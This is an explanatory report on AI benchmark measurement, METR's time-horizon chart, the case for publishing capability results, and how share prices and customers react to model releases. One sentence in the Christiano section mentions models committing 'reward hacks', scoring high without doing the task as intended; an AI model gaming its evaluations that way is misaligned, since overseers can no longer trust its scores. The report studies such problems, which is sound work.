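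Suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and picks one at random after the developer has finished. The developer then does best by aiming for a high average over all the tasks it thinks might come up. If it thinks any of the ten skills could be tested, it will work on all ten, even though the evaluator can test only four. The method works because the developer overestimates how much the test covers, so it would not work if everyone knew that the hidden test consisted of Python bugs.

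The result therefore depends on what the developer expects. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss, compared with the best possible system, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π̃).

Here μ is how much each task matters to society, and π̃ is how likely the developer thinks each task is to come up. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the weight that would have to move to make the two match. B is the most that the choice of system can change the score on any single task. If society's needs are 40 percent coding, 30 percent medicine and 30 percent law, and the developer expects 50, 30 and 20, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B.

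### How repeated testing gives the secret away

A score from one random task is too noisy to publish. If an evaluator draws k tasks at random from a much larger pool, the average score is typically off by about σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of scores on single tasks. If σ is 40 points, the error is about 13 points with ten tasks and 6 with fifty.

But larger tests also teach the developer more about what the evaluator tends to ask. If the developer has seen m tasks so far and there are |F| possible tasks, Truong and colleagues show that the loss is at most

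4Bm/(m + |F|).

With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed in each round, the limit after one round is 200B/1,050, or 0.19B. After six rounds it is 0.92B, and after seven it is 1.04B. The loss can never be greater than B, so the limit is no longer useful from the seventh round on. If the evaluator revealed only ten tasks at a time, the limit would not exceed B until the 34th round.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so the developer may still have gained little by the seventh round. The proof also assumes that the developer knows every possible task, starts with correct beliefs about what society needs, and sees the tasks after each round. An evaluator who published only the total score would reveal less to the developer.

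Writing new questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the developer is learning which kinds the evaluator prefers. The evaluator has to add kinds that it has neglected, which it might discover from users' complaints. Let ρ be the share of its selection that it corrects in each round. In the long run, the developer's ability to exploit what it has learned, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

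k/(ρ|F| + k).

With 1,000 possible tasks and a tenth of the selection corrected each round, this is 0.33 if the evaluator reveals 50 tasks at a time and 0.09 if it reveals ten. Without any correction, it could reach 1. Truong and colleagues find that the worst approach is to publish all the tasks and rarely update them, which is what many benchmarks do. But adding new material can be slow. HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

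### Keeping the questions from the developer

Hidden questions are hard to keep from the developer. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there, where the developer could record them. Evaluators have relied on contracts and promises not to keep records. The alternative was for the developer to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which a competitor could use to copy it.

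On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid this choice. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a test in which a Gemini Flash Lite model answers the evaluators' questions in a sealed computing environment. Google can't see the questions and the evaluators can't see the weights, and both sides can verify this with cryptographic checks. The partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

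The announcement included no scores, so readers can't tell from it whether earlier tests had overstated what the model could do. Evaluators also have to trust that the environment, a Google Cloud product, works as described. Even if it does, it protects only the questions. A developer could still train on the same kind of task, or privately test several versions and release the one with the best score, as developers do on Arena.

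### Trusting a test that nobody can read

Secret questions have a different problem, which is that outsiders can't check whether the test is any good. Three reviewers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, and dozens were still faulty. Outside researchers could study those tasks because they were public. If the tasks had been secret, the public would have depended on the test's owner to look for faults and admit to them.

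Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, warn that a company that owns a secret test and sells services to developers might shape the test to suit those customers. Developers also run secret tests of their own. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE test, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent and its predecessor 68.5 percent. OpenAI did not disclose what the test contained or who had checked it.

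Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private and making the design public. The evaluator would publish what the test is meant to measure, how the scoring works, and evidence that the scores mean what the evaluator says they do. Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. AI evaluators could publish similar studies of how well their scores predict performance at work, though few have the data. Ganhotra would also require every published score, including those from companies' internal tests, to come with the results of audits and checks for leaks.

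### The money still follows the score

A high score can attract investment whether the test is hidden or public. Benchmarks affected funding long before language models, and Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the work on training on the test task, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 test of speech recognition in which the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. The result contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012 a neural network's success on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, helped revive the field.

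In the linear model of the loop, hidden questions reduce the test-specific part of k but leave the part that comes from investment. They might increase the investment part, because investors and customers have more reason to act on a score they trust. In the earlier illustration, the score settled at 61.1 once the test-specific part was gone and k was 0.1. If greater trust raised k to 0.15, the score would settle at 61.8, and all of it would be ability. To weaken the investment part of the loop, an evaluator would have to withhold the scores from at least some of the people who act on them.

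## METR's time horizon chart and the claim that it speeds up progress

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. In March 2025 it published a chart showing that the length of software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described how, by February 2026, it could seem as if the whole tech world was waiting for the next update. METR keeps many of its tasks secret but publishes the results, so the chart is a good case for examining whether published results raise later ones by attracting investment. Some AI safety researchers believe the chart is helping to cause the progress it measures.

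### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

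METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

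P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls. Suppose h is five hours and b is 1. The model should then complete 80 percent of tasks that take people 75 minutes, 50 percent of five-hour tasks and 20 percent of 20-hour tasks.

Actual results are less smooth. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code would probably be quicker.

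### From minutes to 16 hours

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The estimate fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024.

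Some of this change came from the new tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. This made the line steeper, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

The estimates below are from that revision, except for the last two models.

| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
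|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
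| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and the new model got halfway there within weeks. Cotra doesn't take the figure literally, because METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, and when a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50 percent. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as already nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

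The trend is much more certain than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The trend could still be off if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

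METR updated its tests again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on skills that matter for automating AI research. According to its full title, these skills are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

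### The comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, first described the trend, and over time it became a schedule for the industry. Chip companies expected their rivals to keep up with it, so they invested enough to keep up too. In 2000 Moore said it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", the term Merton used for the bank run.

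A critic who had written one of METR's tasks argued in 2026 that the time horizon chart similarly helps make its own forecast come true, because investors who expect the trend to continue give extra money to the companies that can continue it. The argument doesn't depend on developers training on METR's tasks or even aiming for a longer horizon, though the critic suspects some do aim for one.

The chart reaches people with money and influence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share it. The article also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

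The critic's best evidence is *2026*, a January 2026 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia. It names the performance of AI agents on long tasks as the "one exponential curve to bet on". An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions towards a goal. Sequoia extrapolates from METR's seven-month doubling time that agents should reliably do a day of an expert's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. It encourages start-up founders to plan for this.

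The first date follows from Sequoia's estimate that agents could already work reliably for about 30 minutes. Getting from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings. At seven months each, they take 28 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. At METR's revised rate of 131 days per doubling, they would take only 17 months.

The essay shows that Sequoia, a leading investor, used the chart to argue for building AI agents, but not that it invested more because of the chart. Sequoia also thought that coding agents had crossed an important threshold in the previous few weeks, and it thanked people at OpenAI and Anthropic for reading drafts. An investor with those contacts would probably have been enthusiastic about agents anyway. Share prices show more directly how investors react to AI news.

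If the chart persuaded investors to pay for 10 percent more computing power, which would be a very large effect for one chart, it would bring AI progress forward by roughly four weeks. This estimate assumes that the time horizon of the best models rises in proportion to the computing power used to train AI. Historically, both have grown three- to fourfold a year. Horizons would then be 10 percent longer, which is 0.14 of a doubling, and each doubling takes about seven months. If the chart instead made spending grow faster every year, the effect would build up over time.

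### What METR and the AI companies reply

A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, has argued that the world doesn't look the way we would expect if the chart's main effect were to drive investment in self-improving AI. In that case, companies would ask METR how to make their models better at acting independently, large customers would choose between AI suppliers by comparing time horizons, and published or leaked company roadmaps would include targets something like a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

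The researcher also doubts the comparison with Moore's law. That trend probably sped up progress by letting chip companies plan the next generation in advance, which is much harder to do with time horizons. METR can measure a model's horizon only once the model exists, and the estimate may be off by a factor of two.

These are good tests of whether the chart has become a target for the industry, but weaker tests of its effect on investment, because an investor could see the chart and invest in AI without any company adopting a target. Companies also keep most of their roadmaps private, so outsiders might not know about such a target.

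A commenter who appears to work at a leading AI company said that the company had reasons to care about long tasks and AI research, but that METR's benchmark had "nothing to do with it". The commenter added that ordinary users don't know or care about benchmark results when they choose a model. The claim about METR's benchmark is plausible, since a company that sells coding agents would want them to handle longer tasks whatever METR published. But this is one person's account, and an employee may not know why investors offered the company money.

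To discourage a race, METR doesn't publish a leaderboard, and its original paper didn't colour the models by company. The researcher also considered releasing results less often, publicizing them less or making a worse benchmark, but found none of these appealing at the time. METR's policy is to publish a result for any public model once it has an estimate it can stand behind, so a developer can't keep a poor result off the chart.

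### Did progress speed up after the chart?

Analysts usually date the start of the faster trend to early 2024, about a year before METR published the chart. If publication had caused the faster trend, it should have started afterwards. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, also started to rise faster around early 2024.

METR's figures show the same thing. Before METR published the chart, the horizon grew twelvefold in about nine months, from five minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next twelvefold increase, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, took more than 11 months. On this measure, progress was no faster after publication than just before it, although the wide interval for Opus 4.6 makes the comparison imprecise.

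Other calculations are less favourable to METR. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The shorter doubling time is consistent with the chart having sped up progress, but that explanation is unlikely because a model takes months to train and test. Investment prompted by a chart published in March could hardly have done much for models released by August.

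A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

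Most of the rise between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easy range, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from the scale rather than from faster progress. For the same reason, the twelvefold rise after publication probably represents more improvement than the rise before it. Given the timing, the chart can't have started the faster trend on METR's scale, but it could have helped to keep the trend going or added to it later.

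Progress did speed up after the chart came out, but the speed-up has another likely cause. In 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Investors could have contributed by funding more of that research, but the chart would then be only one of many things that encouraged them.

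The January 2026 revision could be a better test. It raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes without any change in the model, much as Moody's gave companies new grades in 1982 without any change in their finances. If customers or investors respond to the number itself, OpenAI should have benefited from the revision, though the effect might be hard to detect because OpenAI had released newer models by then. Researchers could also compare what happens to similar models with and without a published horizon, since METR evaluates some models late or not at all because its staff are busy.

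### Fourteen tasks

In 2025 the best models' time horizon rose from about one hour to about five. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, so a few tasks could greatly affect the chart.

If those 14 tasks are spread evenly between one hour and four, which is two doublings, there are seven tasks per doubling. Each extra task a model solves then lengthens its horizon by about 10 percent, which equals a month of progress when horizons double every seven months. This is only a rough guide, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks and gives them different weights.

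Results can be uneven across task lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved around 60 percent of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The longer group had only about six tasks, most of them cybersecurity puzzles, which a developer might avoid training on for safety reasons. Those failures pulled the model's estimated horizon down to just under an hour.

A developer could try to lengthen its model's time horizon without seeing the secret tasks. The research paper behind many of them describes what each one is about, so the developer could pay a contractor to write similar tasks and train on those. As with SWE-bench Verified, this training might make the model better at real work or only at this kind of test.

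Developers have reasons to do this even if they never look at the chart. One of the original paper's main authors pointed out in a later note for METR that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where success is easy to check, and METR's tasks also need to be easy to check, so it's hard to design tasks for the chart that don't overstate how well models do elsewhere.

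The evidence doesn't suggest that the whole trend is an artefact of METR's tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in fields that those tasks don't cover, where it shouldn't have appeared if developers had produced the trend by targeting the tasks. The horizons themselves could be very different, and those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

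### How much of the rise shows up at work

METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass its tests and still need a lot of work before anyone can use it.

Data from inside AI companies suggest the same. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks its employees had given them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80 percent success, a stricter standard than the usual 50 percent. For the same models, METR's trend implied horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

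Naam had to estimate the first set of horizons from Epoch AI's index, so the ratios don't compare two direct measurements. Employees may also give AI harder or vaguer tasks than METR does, and some may be impossible. The test and workplace horizons could be doubling at the same rate, so a large gap between them doesn't by itself mean the trend is inflated. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, some of the recent growth on the chart is probably specific to METR's tests.

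Even then, the chart may not be the cause, because training on tasks that are easy to check would produce the same gap even if METR had not published its results. The chart could still make the consequences worse if investors read a time horizon on well-defined tasks as a forecast of how much office work AI can do.

### Christiano's argument for publishing

The team that became METR, then called ARC Evals, faced this problem before the chart existed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped set up the team, encouraged it to publish more. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that better public knowledge of what AI can do would reduce the risk of AI taking over, even if it also increased investment. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

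He thought the downside was fairly small partly because progress made now can use up easy improvements that someone would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also thought a day of preparation would be about twice as useful once AI was very powerful, because researchers could study the dangerous systems directly and governments would be more attentive.

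If c is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect of gaining one day of progress is

c × v − 1.

The result is zero when c = 0.5 and v = 2, so the acceleration does no net harm. It is a gain of 0.8 of a day when c = 0.9 and a loss of one day when c = 0. This calculation leaves out other harms and benefits, and Christiano still thought more investment was somewhat harmful overall.

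The half-day figure rests on the premise that agents are neglected, which looks much weaker in 2026. Christiano contrasted the billions of dollars going into larger language models with the millions that might be going into agents. Agents still had many easy improvements left, which early investment could use up. He noted that this wouldn't apply everywhere, because speeding up all kinds of progress by one day must bring advanced AI one day closer. The average given back is therefore zero, and heavily funded fields should be below that average. Agents have since become the product that Sequoia tells founders to build. By Christiano's reasoning, c for agents may now be zero or even negative.

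He also favoured agents because they seemed unusually safe. They worked in steps that people could follow, and he thought they might become as useful as people before they began to cheat seriously on their goals. That premise has weakened too. Sequoia credits reinforcement learning with teaching agents to stay on track for longer, and METR now checks its test runs for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

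Other premises have held up better. Christiano expected information about capabilities to matter most to outsiders, because people who build AI already know what it can do. The METR researcher similarly argues that AI companies already believe in self-improving AI and aim for it, while the public doesn't. Christiano also pointed out that enthusiasts were already investing so heavily that shortages of chips and trained researchers limited what more money could achieve. Investment is far higher now, so one more reason for enthusiasm probably makes even less difference.

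The benefits are the hardest part to check. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, mainly by helping governments and AI companies take suitable precautions. METR's researcher says the chart helps METR inform policymakers and advise companies on their safety policies. The critic replies that the chart has been more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public, although governments may be an exception. Nobody has measured how much either effect changes the risk. If Christiano's guess was right in 2023, publishing would still be worthwhile today unless the harms had grown at least fivefold relative to the benefits.

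The answer may also depend on what is published. Christiano wanted the team to share details of how agents worked and where they failed, and he doubted that such details had much effect on the pace of research. Anthropic seems to disagree. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It may also have had commercial reasons. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Rivals can learn from a time horizon how well a model performs, but not how its developer achieved that performance, so publishing one should help them less than publishing the details Anthropic removed.

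## Share prices and customers after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If published results bring AI companies money, as METR's critic argues, a new model's high score should affect share prices. The releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, offer a way to check this. Both models scored close to the best American ones, and share prices fell after both releases. But different companies lost the most each time, which helps separate the effect of a high score from that of a low cost.

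### Similar scores, different prices

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the two releases. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and science tests, but its low price was more surprising. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $2.19 per million of output, about one twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview. The computing power to train R1's base model reportedly cost $5.6 million, against an estimated $79 million for GPT-4. The $5.6 million figure left out earlier research, and outside analysts later questioned DeepSeek's claims about costs.

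Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. K3 was somewhat cheaper than either. Moonshot charged about half as much per token as OpenAI, but K3 used a lot of tokens, so running the index still cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was also the slowest of the six models in Taboga's comparison.

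The American stock market fell by the same amount after R1 and K3, but Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost far more after R1 than after K3. After K3, the shares that fell the most were those of Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese competitors of K3's developer, Moonshot.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
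| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

### What an event window can show

The dates in the table are event windows, the periods around a piece of news over which researchers measure the change in a price. A short window leaves less time for other news to affect the price, but it can miss trades by investors who heard early or reacted late. Taboga measures from the close of trading on the first day to the close on the last, so the January figures cover one trading day and the July figures cover two.

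Researchers usually subtract an estimate of how the share price would have moved without the news. Taboga does not, but subtracting the change in world technology shares gives a rough version. This leaves Nvidia with a fall of 12.8 percentage points in January 2025 and only 0.2 points in July 2026. Zhipu's fall is still 30.7 points and MiniMax's 12.7. The January figure for Nvidia is probably too small, because Nvidia is a large part of the technology index.

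Even the adjusted figures don't show how much of the falls the models caused. Companies were reporting their earnings during both windows. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have exaggerated a release's effect or hidden part of it, so Taboga warns that the falls are not even upper limits on that effect. He calls them descriptive and does not try to isolate the effect of either model.

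DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but the window starts four days later because that was when prices moved. Choosing a window after seeing the prices makes it more likely to contain a large change.

### Was it the score or the cost?

DeepSeek published R1's scores the day it released the model. Shares fell sharply only after the first usage figures and outside analyses had circulated, which suggests that the scores alone did not alarm investors. According to market commentary at the time, investors feared that developers who could build a leading model so cheaply would need fewer chips. Over the following year that fear proved wrong. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier.

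K3's standing on the benchmarks was similar to R1's, but it came with no claim of a cheap breakthrough, and Nvidia fell only about as much as other technology shares. This supports Taboga's view that cost explains most of Nvidia's earlier fall. However, investors had had 18 months to get used to strong Chinese models, so K3's score may have surprised them less.

The fall in Zhipu's share price is better evidence that capability matters to investors. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 took that position although running the index cost 3.4 times as much with K3 as with GLM-5.2. The share prices of large Chinese companies that also develop AI, such as Alibaba and Tencent, hardly fell. Taboga's explanation is that these companies have other businesses and established customers, while Zhipu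 and MiniMax depend mainly on their models.

But Moonshot announced K3 and its benchmark score at the same time. A strong new competitor would have hurt Zhipu even without any published benchmark results, because customers could have tried K3 for themselves. The reflexive loop requires the published score to have an effect of its own, and neither the R1 release nor the K3 release can show that.

Zhipu's loss also shows that one developer's high score can take money away from others, just as law schools in a ranking can gain at one another's expense. If Zhipu had been about to sell a fixed number of new shares, it would have raised 35 percent less after K3 than two days before. The loop strength k could therefore be positive for each developer's own score even if publicity added little to the total money available for AI.

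### Investors can react to an inflated score

Share prices could also respond to a score that overstates what a model can do. Taboga discusses distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, as one way this might happen. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending about 3.4 million queries to Anthropic's Claude models as part of a large campaign to extract their abilities. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training used such data.

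A model trained this way may learn the right answers without learning how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a probability ε of going wrong at each step, the probability that it goes wrong at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

With a 1 percent chance of error per step, a five-step task fails about 5 percent of the time and a 100-step task about 63 percent of the time. A copied model could therefore do nearly as well as the original on short questions and much worse on long tasks. As Taboga puts it, "benchmarks are what markets observe", so investors might not notice the difference.

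K3's results don't fit this pattern well, though. It came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test built from long business projects, the kind of work a copied model should struggle with.

### Studies of many releases

Two releases are too few to separate the effect of AI news from everything else that moves share prices, so other researchers have averaged over dozens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. The paper measures how closely each company's share price followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the 20% of companies that followed it most closely with the 20% that followed it least.

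Over the five trading days surrounding 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed companies' shares outperformed by 1.7 percent. Adjusting for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent price trends, reduced the gap to 0.9 percent and weakened the evidence for it. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

This supports the idea that investors react to major releases. But Borri and colleagues classified releases by developer, not by score, so a disappointing model from OpenAI would count as a frontier release. The companies that gained were also mostly not AI developers, so their higher share prices don't fund new models. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, and the average exposure of high-technology companies was close to zero.

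Another group of studies looks at government bonds. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term yields on US government bonds instead fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. They studied 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and chose these developers because they were most consistently near the top of Arena's ranking.

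To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the many kinds of bond they had tested, they found a 3.9 percent probability of a result this extreme when the window covered 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the probability was 13.2 percent, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

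They also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to judge what each release revealed. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases that moved the forecast earlier, so investors seem to have reacted to what a release implied about the speed of progress. It is unclear why signs of faster progress would lower yields. Investors may have expected slower consumption growth, or the gains from AI may have gone to wealthy people who save more and buy bonds.

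*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, for a total of 47 releases. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the 24 closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the 23 open ones. Taken together, the releases had no clear effect on yields.

Björkegren's study also contains the most direct test of whether scores explain the changes in yields. He divided the models by whether they were above or below the median Arena score, and then by how far each was from the best score when it was released. Neither division explained the changes consistently, but whether a model was open or closed did.

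This is evidence that investors don't respond strongly to scores, but it has limits. Björkegren took the scores from a list dated August 2025, so they may differ from the ones investors saw when an older model came out. Dividing 47 releases in half also leaves small groups. And bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so investors could ignore a model's score when buying government bonds and still use it to value the model's developer.

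### Only surprises move prices

All these studies share a deeper problem, which is that prices respond to the difference between what happens and what investors expected. If everyone expects a model to score 57 and it does, its developer's value may not change that day, even if investors have been paying more for months because they expected a good score. A study of release dates would then find no effect of scores, even though the effect had been large.

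Researchers could use prediction markets, which record expectations before the result is known, to compare how share prices react to expected and unexpected leaders of Arena's ranking. Traders on these markets can buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if a particular company's model leads the ranking on a given date. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders think the company has roughly a 30 percent chance of leading.

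Trading in these contracts for November 2026 came to about $1.95 million. The winnings go to traders and don't directly fund AI development, but they reward people for knowing or changing the ranking. Someone who has seen an unreleased model's private score has an advantage. In August 2025, the price of a contract on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to rise four days before the release, according to Björkegren. The traders may have had inside information or just read public hints well.

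A trader could also try to change the ranking by voting. For a model with 30,000 votes against equally strong opponents, about 350 more wins would raise its Arena score by four points, which was roughly one place in the part of the ranking where Cohere ran its tests. The trader would have to recognise the unnamed model from its answers, and Arena might notice the pattern and discard the votes. But the contracts give some people a reason to try, and these votes would inflate the score without any improvement in the model.

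### Do customers follow the scores?

A developer can also earn money from customers, even if no investor reacts to its score. Usage data show that customers care about more than the ranking. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a study that Taboga cites. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90 percent of the closed models' performance.

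Customers may have paid eight times as much because they valued the last 10 percent of performance. Taboga emphasises other reasons, such as reliability, the effort of switching, and contracts that make someone responsible if things go wrong. A hospital or a bank may not be able to use a model without such a contract, whatever its score.

The situation had changed by the following summer. Taboga estimated weekly use on OpenRouter at three points in time, counting only closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as American.

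| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Leading American closed models (trillion tokens) | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

American closed models held the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index when K3 came out, yet their share of use had fallen by nearly two-thirds in six months. Customers had moved some of their work to cheaper models despite the leading scores. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

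But spending matters more to the loop than tokens. If the average prices from 2025 still applied, and all the other models cost as little as open ones, the American closed models would have received about 70 percent of the spending with 23 percent of the tokens. This estimate is rough because prices have probably changed since then, but it shows how the highest-scoring developers could still receive most of the money after losing most of the traffic.

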